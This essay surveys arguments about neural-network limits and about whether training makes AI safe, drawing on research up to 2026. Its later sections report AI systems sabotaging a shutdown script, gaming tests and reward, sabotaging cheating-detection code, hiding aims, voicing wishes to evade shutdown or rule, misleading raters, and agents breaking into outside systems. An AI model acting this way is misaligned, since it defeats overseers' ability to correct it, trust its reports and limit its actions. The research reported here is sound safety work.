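The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised the oldest of these objections in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property of thought they called systematicity. A symbolic system has this property because it builds both sentences from the same symbols by the same rule. But in many networks of the 1980s, a single unit might stand for the whole situation of John loving the girl, and its connections recorded only which other units it made more or less active. An engineer could easily build a network that represented the first sentence and had no way to represent the second.

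Fodor and Pylyshyn said that nothing in a network's design made it systematic, whereas in people systematicity is no accident. They did not say that a systematic network was impossible, and they allowed that a network might implement a symbol system, much as a chip implements a program. In that case, according to the summary of *The architecture of cognition rethinking Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity challenge* (2014), studying the network would reveal only details of the "neural substrate". In *Systematicity redux*, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin states the challenge as a dilemma. If networks cannot explain systematic thought, they are not an adequate theory of the mind, and if they explain it by implementing a language of thought, they are not an alternative to the language of thought.

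This dilemma is serious for psychologists, but it matters much less to someone estimating what machines might do, because a network that implements a symbol system can do whatever the symbol system can.

In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) identified the premise that limited the argument's scope, which was that networks do without structured representations. They pointed out that network researchers had been trying to build such representations since at least 1981. By 1994, people had offered at least half a dozen models as answers to the argument. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists them and says it was generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Philosophers disagreed about what a network would have to do to meet it.

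### SCAN and the effect of training

In 2018 the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the linguist Marco Baroni brought quantitative evidence to the dispute with SCAN, a test that pairs about 20,000 short commands with the actions they call for. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "walk and jump left" becomes WALK LTURN JUMP. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read, and varied which commands they held back for the test.

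| What the network saw in training | What it had to do in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| "Turn left" only by itself, other commands in full | Combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Jump" only by itself, other commands in full | Combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

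Fodor and Pylyshyn had been right about these networks when trained this way. The networks did almost perfectly on new commands that resembled the old ones, but failed almost completely at "jump twice", even though they had learned "jump" and been trained on "walk twice". A person who learns a new verb can immediately use it with "twice".

The training set explains much of the failure. Every example with the word "jump" consisted of that word alone, so a network could fit the data perfectly by treating "jump" as a command that never combines with anything. The networks did better with "turn left" because its action also occurs in commands such as "walk left". They also started with random connection strengths and saw only this one tiny language, while a person has years of experience with other verbs.

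In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Lake and Baroni changed the training. They trained a small standard transformer, with about 1.4 million adjustable numbers, on a long series of miniature languages instead of a single one. In each round the words had new meanings, and the network saw a few worked examples before carrying out instructions that combined the words in new ways. Memorising a word's meaning didn't help in later rounds, so the network had to learn how to combine whatever meanings the examples supplied. On a test with invented words, the network gave the systematic answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 80.7% for human volunteers. On three of SCAN's tests of recombination, including the one with "jump", it scored at least 99.78%.

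Lake and Baroni also trained the same transformer in the ordinary way, and it made at least seven times as many errors on these tests. That difference can only come from training, not from the transformer being a newer architecture than the recurrent networks of 2018. Even with the new method, the network got every answer wrong on commands that needed longer outputs than any in training.

Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google had already found another way around that problem in 2022. They took a large language model that OpenAI had trained mostly on text and computer code and, without changing its connection strengths, showed it 14 examples of how to split a long command into shorter ones, solve those in order, and use each answer in the next. The model then scored at least 99% on every version of SCAN, including the one with longer outputs. It scored only 16% when they asked it to reason step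 by step without first splitting the command. SCAN had been public for years and may have been in its training data, but a model that had simply memorised the answers would not have done so badly under the other instructions.

Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that all this shows only that a network can be made systematic, which they never denied, and that people still cannot help thinking systematically. But then their argument could have given little reassurance about AI risk. They claimed that systematicity would not follow automatically from a network's design, and developers have since obtained it by other means.

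### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the transformer passes its internal numbers once through a fixed stack of layers. Theorems from the early 2020s show limits on what it can compute in one pass by comparing it with a circuit, a collection of simple gates wired together without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if any of them is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. A threshold gate, a simpler version of Rosenblatt's output unit, outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates that a signal passes through from input to output.

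Any one circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem in general takes a series of circuits, one for each length n. The class TC⁰ (the T stands for threshold) contains the problems that such a series can solve under two conditions:

- The depth stays below some fixed number however large n becomes.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

Each gate in a TC⁰ circuit may have any number of inputs. The perceptron could not compute parity when each of its tests covered only part of the picture, but a layered network can. Parity is in TC⁰ because a circuit built like that network keeps the same depth as the picture grows.

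William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and Noah Smith showed in 2022 that a transformer with a simplified form of attention stays within TC⁰, and Merrill and Sabharwal extended the result to more realistic transformers the next year. In outline, the proof goes like this:

1. A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, the same for ten tokens as for ten thousand.
2. Suppose that each of its internal numbers has a number of bits proportional to log n. That is enough to record a position in the text, but too little to store the whole text in one number.
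3. Within a layer, the transformer multiplies and compares such numbers, and attention adds up as many as n of them. Threshold circuits of a fixed depth can do each of these things, including the long sum.
4. A layer therefore corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth, and so does a fixed number of layers in a row. Attention compares every token with every other, which makes about n² pairs, so the number of gates stays within a power of n.

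One task this probably rules out is tracking five cups in a row through a list of n instructions, each of which rearranges them, and giving the final order. One can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million. Nobody knows how to stop the number of rounds from growing with the list while using a reasonable number of gates. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, which would put the task outside TC⁰, but they have not proved it. If they are right, every transformer, however it is trained, fails at the task in a single pass once the list is long enough. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) mention a more practical example in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Under similar widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits cannot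 solve certain problems of planning a series of actions with uncertain results.

The limit changes when the model can write. Each token that it produces becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model working on the cups can write down their order after the first instruction, then read that order and apply the second, and so on. No single pass does more than one rearrangement, which is easy, but a thousand passes in a row do a thousand. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out in 2024 how much this adds:

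| Tokens of working for an input of length n | What the whole system can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can track, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a power of n |

The results in the last two rows assume small changes to how the transformer rescales its internal numbers, but no change to its depth. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a related result the same year, and trained small transformers to compose rearrangements like those of the cups. The shallow ones did far better when they could write intermediate steps.

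In a 2024 interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that language models reason in a very primitive way, citing as evidence that they use a constant amount of computation on each token. The premise was roughly correct, but a model that writes a thousand tokens before it answers uses about a thousand times as much computation as one that answers in a single token. That September, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write long reasoning before answering. It still handled one token per pass, so the theorem about the limits of a single pass still applied to each one, but people could conclude much less from it about the whole system.

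The theorems also do not establish the length at which a given model will fail. They describe what happens as n grows without limit, and the fixed depth may be large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count up to 11,662 simple operations in sequence in one pass through Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, at its maximum input length. A proof that some transformer can do a task if it writes enough steps does not show that training will produce it, just as the universal approximation theorem did not show that backpropagation would find the right weights. The bound is still useful because it gives safety researchers a reason to expect long reasoning to appear in text they can read.

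### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

LeCun had a more famous objection, which he put on a slide in 2023 under the statement that autoregressive language models "are doomed". Autoregressive means that the model produces each token from the ones before it, including its own. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still acceptable is then

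P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of being correct. For 1,000 tokens, about two pages of text, the probability is roughly 0.004%. LeCun concluded that a model of this type could not be made reliable without a major redesign.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. LeCun himself called independence a very strong assumption in the 2024 interview. Suppose instead that a model makes no errors on 90% of questions and goes wrong at one token in ten on the rest. It still averages one error per hundred tokens, but about 90% of its 1,000-token answers are correct.

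Correction makes as much difference. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong at any step with probability e, and a model that has gone wrong notices and recovers at any step with probability r. The probability that it is on the right track after n steps is

P = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r)) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the second term shrinks toward zero and P settles at about 91%, whether after a thousand steps or a million. Even if a model corrects only one mistake in ten at each step, P at 1,000 steps is about 20,000 times what LeCun's formula predicts.

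Both formulas are simplifications, since mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Akshit Sinha and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models erred more often when the earlier text contained their own errors, which is worse than if errors were independent. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

Figures for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, show how much e and r had changed by then. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 used a total of 33.5 million tokens for six attempts at each of 100 puzzles, or about 56,000 tokens per attempt, and solved 75.7% of them. With e = 0.01 and no corrections, the chance of completing one attempt of that length would be less than one in 10²⁴⁰. Even if only one of the six attempts at each solved puzzle succeeded,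 fatal errors could have occurred no more than about once in 30,000 tokens. The more natural explanation is that much of what o3 wrote was wrong and that it went back and tried something else, which is how ARC Prize describes its search.

By 2026 models were completing much longer tasks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. A proof is a hard test of LeCun's argument because one uncorrected false step invalidates the proof.

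LeCun was nonetheless describing a real problem. The chatbots of early 2023 usually answered in one go, and an early mistake in a long answer often spoiled the rest. Measurements of later systems have also shown the exponential decline. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models tasks that it had timed with human experts. Toby Ord, who had worked on the reliability of safety arguments, found that the results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute that a person would need. A model with a 50% chance of success at a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance at two hours, and would reach 80% only on tasks of about 19 minutes. So within one model, success did fall with task length much as LeCun had said. But METR also found that the length of task at which models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On Ord's account,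 the failure rate halved with each doubling, and LeCun's formula has no term for this improvement. He had treated e as a property of autoregressive models in general, but developers kept reducing it while the models still produced one token at a time.

### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued in 2019 that most tests of AI measure skill, and that a developer can make a system skilled at any task with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles to do this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be that every shape drops to the bottom of the grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles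 easy, and memorised answers are of little use because each puzzle has its own rule.

Language models did badly on ARC for years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although programs that just tried combinations of simple operations had reached as much as 50%. In a podcast interview in June 2024, Chollet said that whether larger language models alone could solve ARC was an empirical question, but he doubted they ever would. The same month, he and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than a million dollars in prizes.

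Six months later o3 scored 75.7%, and a version that used 172 times as much computation scored 87.5%. The o3 that ARC Prize tested had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles, so it had already seen the format. The higher-scoring version cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Chollet nevertheless called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating.

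In his report of the result, Chollet also explained which systems his criticism had covered. He thought of an ordinary language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human text. A prompt retrieves one of them and the model runs it, which he called "memorize, fetch, apply". Such a model can become good at anything its training data covers, but it cannot combine stored pieces into a new program for a new task. He believed that o3 could do this by searching through many possible chains of thought while working on the puzzle, probably with a second model to judge them. Each chain of thought served as a new program written in English. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports a later version of this account, in which he said that his point had been about making pretrained models larger, and that even GPT-4.5, a very large one, had scored only about 10%.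 He said the change in 2024 was that models began to adapt while they were being used.

Chollet had good grounds for making this distinction, though critics often redraw their claims after losing. His doubts in 2024 had been about language models on their own, and he had already said that the most promising alternative was to use a neural network to guide a search for programs. He had also tied his claim to a public test, so everyone could see when it stopped being true.

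Chollet had less support for his claim that o3's result on ARC-AGI "proves that architecture is everything", because OpenAI had not said how o3 worked. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese, who described o3's predecessor, o1, as "just an LLM trained with RL" (a language model trained with reinforcement learning). Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI likewise thought that each model might be a single language model producing tokens in the usual way. If so, the architecture had hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, but the training had, and so had the amount of text that the model wrote before answering. Anyone who was reassured by Chollet's criticism and waited for a new architecture before reconsidering would have missed this change.

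ARC Prize meanwhile made harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the grids but combines several rules in one puzzle. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24%. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the buttons do, work out the goal and reach it. Untrained people can finish all the games, but the news site The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

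Part of the difficulty came from how the testers ran the models. ARC Prize's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes down. OpenAI objected that this discarded the reasoning its model relied on. In OpenAI's own runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two ordinary settings, one that retained past reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. Those runs started from a higher base than the official score of 7.8%. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer as fair.

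In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results under both conditions, at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Model keeps only its own notes | Past reasoning retained |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than effort, since Astra did much better with its past reasoning and no extra effort than with its own notes and maximum effort. But memory does not explain all of Astra's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, and Astra scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6 under the standard setup. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's architecture, but Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thinks better training methods and data account for most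 of the improvement.

ARC Prize, which built the test, had also wrongly forecast that models, even when they finished a game, would need many more actions than a person to find out how it worked. With its past reasoning retained, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI, and points out that it said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. By November GPT-6.2 had scored 100%.

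Astra's notes also bear on the 1988 argument. While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, their positions and the order of its planned moves. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product now builds them. He has a point, since the notes consist of structured symbols, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought systematic reasoning required. But the network devised the notation itself, for games it had never seen. People who expected little from networks because systematic reasoning was said to require symbols had not considered that a network might invent the symbols.

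### Weaknesses that remained in late 2026

The older claims are still true of many models in use. ARC Prize's *Results* for the autumn of 2026 include several new models that do well on the first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and fail at the games in ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. A DeepSeek model released in October scored 94.5% and 5.81%, and Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and 2.82%. Anyone who tested only these models would conclude that language models still cannot learn the rules of an unfamiliar game.

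That conclusion would depend heavily on how people run the models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around an open model from the Qwen series that runs on a single graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. They record confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable pieces of code in files that they consult later. The model had no training on the test games, and the system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The games and the model differ from those in ARC Prize's own tests, so the gap in scores doesn't cleanly measure what the files contribute. Still, an open model's low score under the standard setup is weak evidence of what somebody could get out of it with a few months' work on the surrounding software.

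Success at ARC also doesn't show how well models will do on other tasks. ARC Prize describes its games as small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal, and unlike most problems in the world. Marcus expects Astra to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks and to do best where a computer can check the answer. His forecast fits how these models improved, because reinforcement learning needs a score, and scores are easiest to compute for mathematics, code and games. But the forecast is vague enough that almost any mistake could count as evidence for it.

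Visual perception may be another lasting weakness. ARC scores give little evidence about it, because language models usually receive the grids of the first two versions as rows of numbers. Extra reasoning would probably help less with images than with text. A model can check its written steps against one another, but if it has miscounted the objects in a picture, every later step starts from the wrong count. Anyone relying on this weakness, for instance in a picture test that keeps automated agents off a website, would have to check that the test still works against each new model and each new way of letting a model zoom in and look again.

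## Safety arguments from how language models are trained, 2012 to 2026

Some people expect machines to become very capable but argue that they will still be safe because of how people build or train them. Greater capability alone does not refute this argument, but a change in how the machines are built or trained can. From about 2022, developers made such changes to language models by training them more and more heavily with reinforcement learning and connecting them to software through which they could act.

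### Tools and agents

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool and not an agent. Holden Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and he was reviewing a small one that hoped to give the first superhuman AI benevolent goals. He thought it had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's terms, an agent calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then carries out that action. A tool makes the same calculation but displays the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. As a reason for calm, the proposal needs four premises:

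1. Software works out the best action in one step and does something with the answer in another.
2. Programmers can therefore replace "carry out the action" with "display it".
3. A program that only displays its results has no reason to mislead anyone.
4. People will be content with programs that only display.

Hand-written software separates calculating from acting, and Karnofsky observed that nearly all the software of his day did so. He allowed for exceptions, such as a copied and enhanced human mind that nobody could see into. A language model is another exception. Nobody writes its calculating step, and it produces only text. Whether that text is advice or action depends on whether the surrounding software shows it to a person or runs it as a command. Developers can still require a person to approve each command before it runs. But Karnofsky also expected that person to be able to see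 the calculation behind the advice, and a neural network does not make its calculation transparent.

The premise about misleading people depends on how a system is trained. Google Maps is not rewarded when a driver likes a bad route. Many language models have had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People can give high ratings to correct answers and also to wrong ones that look correct. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts. After RLHF the model was no more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points. Nobody had told the model to deceive people, and it was a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it only displayed text.

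In 2016 the writer Gwern Branwen disputed the premise that people would be content with tool AIs. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* first argues that waiting for a person slows an AI down. If human review takes up a share h of the time a process needs, even an infinitely fast AI can speed up the process by a factor of at most 1/h. When review takes half the time, the process can at most double in speed, which is ruinous in high-speed trading. People can also make the results worse. In tournaments for teams of people and chess programs, the people contributed a great deal at first, but from around 2007 human errors decided more and more games, some as trivial as a misplaced click.

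Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because a system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. He gave a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always refrain from acting. The proof compares ideal systems, and he noted that it assumes enough data for the agent to learn when acting is useless. But for several years the most capable general systems were text predictors with no practice at acting. His forecast about demand has been more accurate. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, uses the example of a driverless taxi. A passenger cannot specify every turn of the wheel, and the car cannot consult anyone in the instant before a collision, so the autonomy that makes the car useful also reduces human control.

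Karnofsky had relied indirectly on the distinction between tools and agents. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled wondering why so few experts worried about AI and guessing that they had good reasons. A strong candidate was this distinction, an argument that was partly his own. After getting to know the field, he concluded that no established discipline had made the risks its subject.

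Tool AI has since returned as a policy. *Keep The Future Human*, a proposal to block uncontrollable AGI, argues that people could get nearly everything they want from tools, and that society must make sure AI remains a tool. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* similarly limits its reassurance to one architecture, in which a language model does the planning, and recommends more support for such systems. Both arguments give a reason to make developers keep to the safer design, so neither depends on predicting that they will. In Assumption-Based Planning, such measures are called shaping actions.

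### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Scientific American*'s *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because both helped our primate ancestors to reproduce. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems have not been through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Even among animals, intelligence does not always come with dominance. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. LeCun and Zador concluded that robots would remain under human command even in the worst case.

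The claim that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to rule applies to any architecture, and later training methods have not undermined it. But concluding that people will stay in command also requires that a machine's goals be the ones people set, which depends on the training algorithm. Samuel could set his checkers program's goal by fixing one term, but a developer who trains a neural network sets a score and gets whatever behaviour scored well. Text prediction also complicates the premise that machines lack a wish to rule because they did not evolve, since language models learned from the writing of people, who did evolve and who wrote a great deal about survival and power.

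Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that a machine would protect itself even without an instinct to do so, because self-preservation is a means to almost any goal. In his reply to LeCun, reposted by Parlons Futur, he said that a machine told to fetch the coffee "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead". But his argument also holds only for some machines, those that foresee that someone may switch them off and put their goal ahead of an instruction to stop. A chess program, for example, has a goal but does nothing to prevent anyone from closing its window.

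In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that o3 stopped interfering when told clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The sabotage looks more like a tendency to complete tasks than a fear of death, and it has nothing to do with dominance. It is still a case of Russell's mechanism, and LeCun and Zador's argument gave no reason to expect it.

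### The text-predictor argument

A popular reassurance about language models is that they only predict text. The philosophically careful version comes from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. According to *Talking about Large Language Models*, someone who asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow that question in human writing. Shanahan denied that such a model has beliefs, since it has no way to check its words against the world. He limited this to the bare model and thought that talk of belief becomes more appropriate when a system has tools, cameras or a robot body. He was discussing how people should describe these systems, and did not claim that they were harmless. The reassurance adds more:

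1. A language model only predicts how a text will continue.
2. Predicting is not pursuing, so a predictor has no goals.
3. The systems that matter are text predictors.

All three premises concern text prediction, and the last is the scope premise. The argument was weak even for models trained without reinforcement learning. People write to achieve goals, so a good predictor of their writing has to continue a half-finished plan with a sensible next step. Branwen added a note to his essay saying that he had thought the idea of a tool behaving like an agent was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only on text, imitated agents. A developer can put such a model in a loop that sends each output to a computer and adds the result to the prompt. The combined system then works toward the goal in the prompt, whether or not the network has any goals.

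Reinforcement learning makes the first premise false as a description of training. In pretraining, the score for each token depends on the probability the model gave to the token that a person actually wrote. In reinforcement learning, a whole response x receives a reward R(x), and no human text need exist for comparison. One common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, with a number β setting the strength of the penalty. The best possible result gives each response the probability

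P_new(x) = P_old(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that one response in a thousand from the original model uses a trick that earns a reward of 1, and that all the others earn 0. With β = 1, the trick's share rises only from 0.1% to about 0.27%, and the model is still mostly a predictor of text. With β = 0.1, its share rises to about 96%. Real training only approximates this optimum, and some later methods leave out the penalty. But the formula shows why "a text predictor with some reinforcement learning added" can describe two very different machines.

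In February 2026 Scott Alexander objected to the phrase "next-token predictor" in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argued that people are also predictors at one level of description, since brains predict their next sensations, but that this does not settle what people are at other levels. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the training objective that models have no goals. It doesn't show that models do have goals, which depends on what training produced. A bare model still does nothing until someone runs it, and each pass still ends in probabilities for one token, though those probabilities no longer have to be estimates of what a person would write.

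### What reward does to a network

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued against the worry that a model shaped so strongly by reward might come to care about reward itself and try to seize control of whatever supplies it. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward, and did not expect reinforcement learning to produce one by default.

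His case rests on how the algorithms use reward. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest, the change to a connection strength w after an action a is

change in w = α × R × (rate at which log P(a) rises with w),

where α is a small constant. The reward R sets how far the network moves, and need never be something the network sees. Suppose that a robot puts a piece of rubbish in the bin with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), which is currently 10%. With α = 1, one success with a reward of 1 raises that probability to about 21%. A reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. An action that the robot never tries has no effect on the network, however large its reward would have been.

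Turner's robot earns its reward while its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations rather than thoughts about reward. If the robot later realises it could press the reward button itself, it may choose not to, because doing so would change it so that it no longer cares about rubbish. Turner also rejected the inference that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people do not make that their goal.

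Part of Turner's argument depends very little on the training algorithm. He held that wherever training uses reward to compute local updates, reward acts by changing the network and does not express a goal. His prediction that agents will not chiefly value reward is narrower. In a note added in 2023, he limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of learning a model of the world and searching it for the best plan. He agreed that AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that searches for the greatest reward, would seize control of its reward. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model.

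The published methods for training reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's in 2025, are closely related to REINFORCE, so its equation still describes them. But the premise about what the network is processing when it receives a reward has changed. A robot trained from scratch has no concept of a grader, but a language model has been trained on text about graders, software tests and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward, and in programming tasks it can often reach the tests. If a model tries to cheat in one attempt in 10,000, a million training attempts will include about a hundred that try to cheat, and the algorithm will reinforce each of those that succeeds. Turner's account of reward predicts this as well as it predicts that a robot rewarded for tidying will learn to tidy.

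### Training on tasks that a model can cheat

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the most direct experiment in November 2025. They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat on programming tests, mainly by training it further on invented documents. One trick was to make the program quit early with a code that the testing software treats as success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, choosing tasks on which these tricks worked.

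The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it got worse on tests for other misconduct that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of trials. When they asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing well behaved while hiding other aims. Ordinary RLHF on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent.

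The effect depended heavily on one line of instructions. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but the wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. Both versions got the same rewards for the same tricks, so they should have turned out alike if reinforcement learning simply taught a model to seek reward. The result fits Turner's view better, because what training strengthened seems to have depended on whether the model was breaking a rule when it earned the reward. This offers little reassurance, since few developers know every loophole in their training tasks and can permit its use in advance.

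Other experiments produced similar changes without reinforcement learning. Mia Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of an assistant gaming a scoring rule on harmless tasks, such as writing a poem. GPT-4.1 then gamed new tasks, and sometimes tried to avoid shutdown or described wanting to rule as a dictator. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples said the insecure code was for a class. In *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported that some models gave such answers up to 50% of the time.

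Ariana Azarbal, Turner and colleagues found in 2025 that training can make a model behave worse even when the rewarded outcomes are good. They told a model to exploit faulty tests, discarded every answer that did so, and trained the model on the honest answers with the instruction removed. The model then exploited tests more often than before, apparently because its honest answers contained traces of reasoning about the exploit, which training also strengthened.

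In all these studies the researchers created the temptation or the bad examples themselves, so the percentages don't measure how often models behave this way in ordinary use. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that the agents had acted against the spirit of values they had been trained to follow in other settings.

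### Belrose and Pope on control

In November 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published the essay *AI is easy to control*, the fullest case that training itself makes AI safe. They put the chance of a catastrophic takeover by AI at about 1%. They argued that parents, schools and laws influence people fairly well without direct access to anyone's brain, and that developers have far more power over a neural network. They argued that this will remain true for superhuman AI.

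| Premise | What it depends on | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can read, copy, reset and alter every number in a network | Access to internals | Still true for whoever holds the numbers |
| Gradient descent, the method that adjusts connection strengths, reworks the whole network and dismantles anything that doesn't help the score, including a secret plot | The training algorithm, and a score that does not reward misconduct | The method is the same, but some tasks reward cheating |
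| Human values are simple and appear throughout human writing, so a model learns them before it could scheme | Text prediction as the first stage of training | Models judge everyday cases well, but later training can change how they act |
| Each controllable generation of AI can help to control the next | Success with the present generation | Unsettled |

Belrose and Pope acknowledged that having access to a network's internals is different from understanding them. They called networks white boxes because an algorithm can use the internal numbers even when no person can interpret them. Some evidence supports them. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples could reverse the kind of broad misconduct that Betley's group had produced. They could also strengthen or weaken the misconduct by finding and adjusting a pattern of internal activity that accompanied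 it, which nobody can do to a person.

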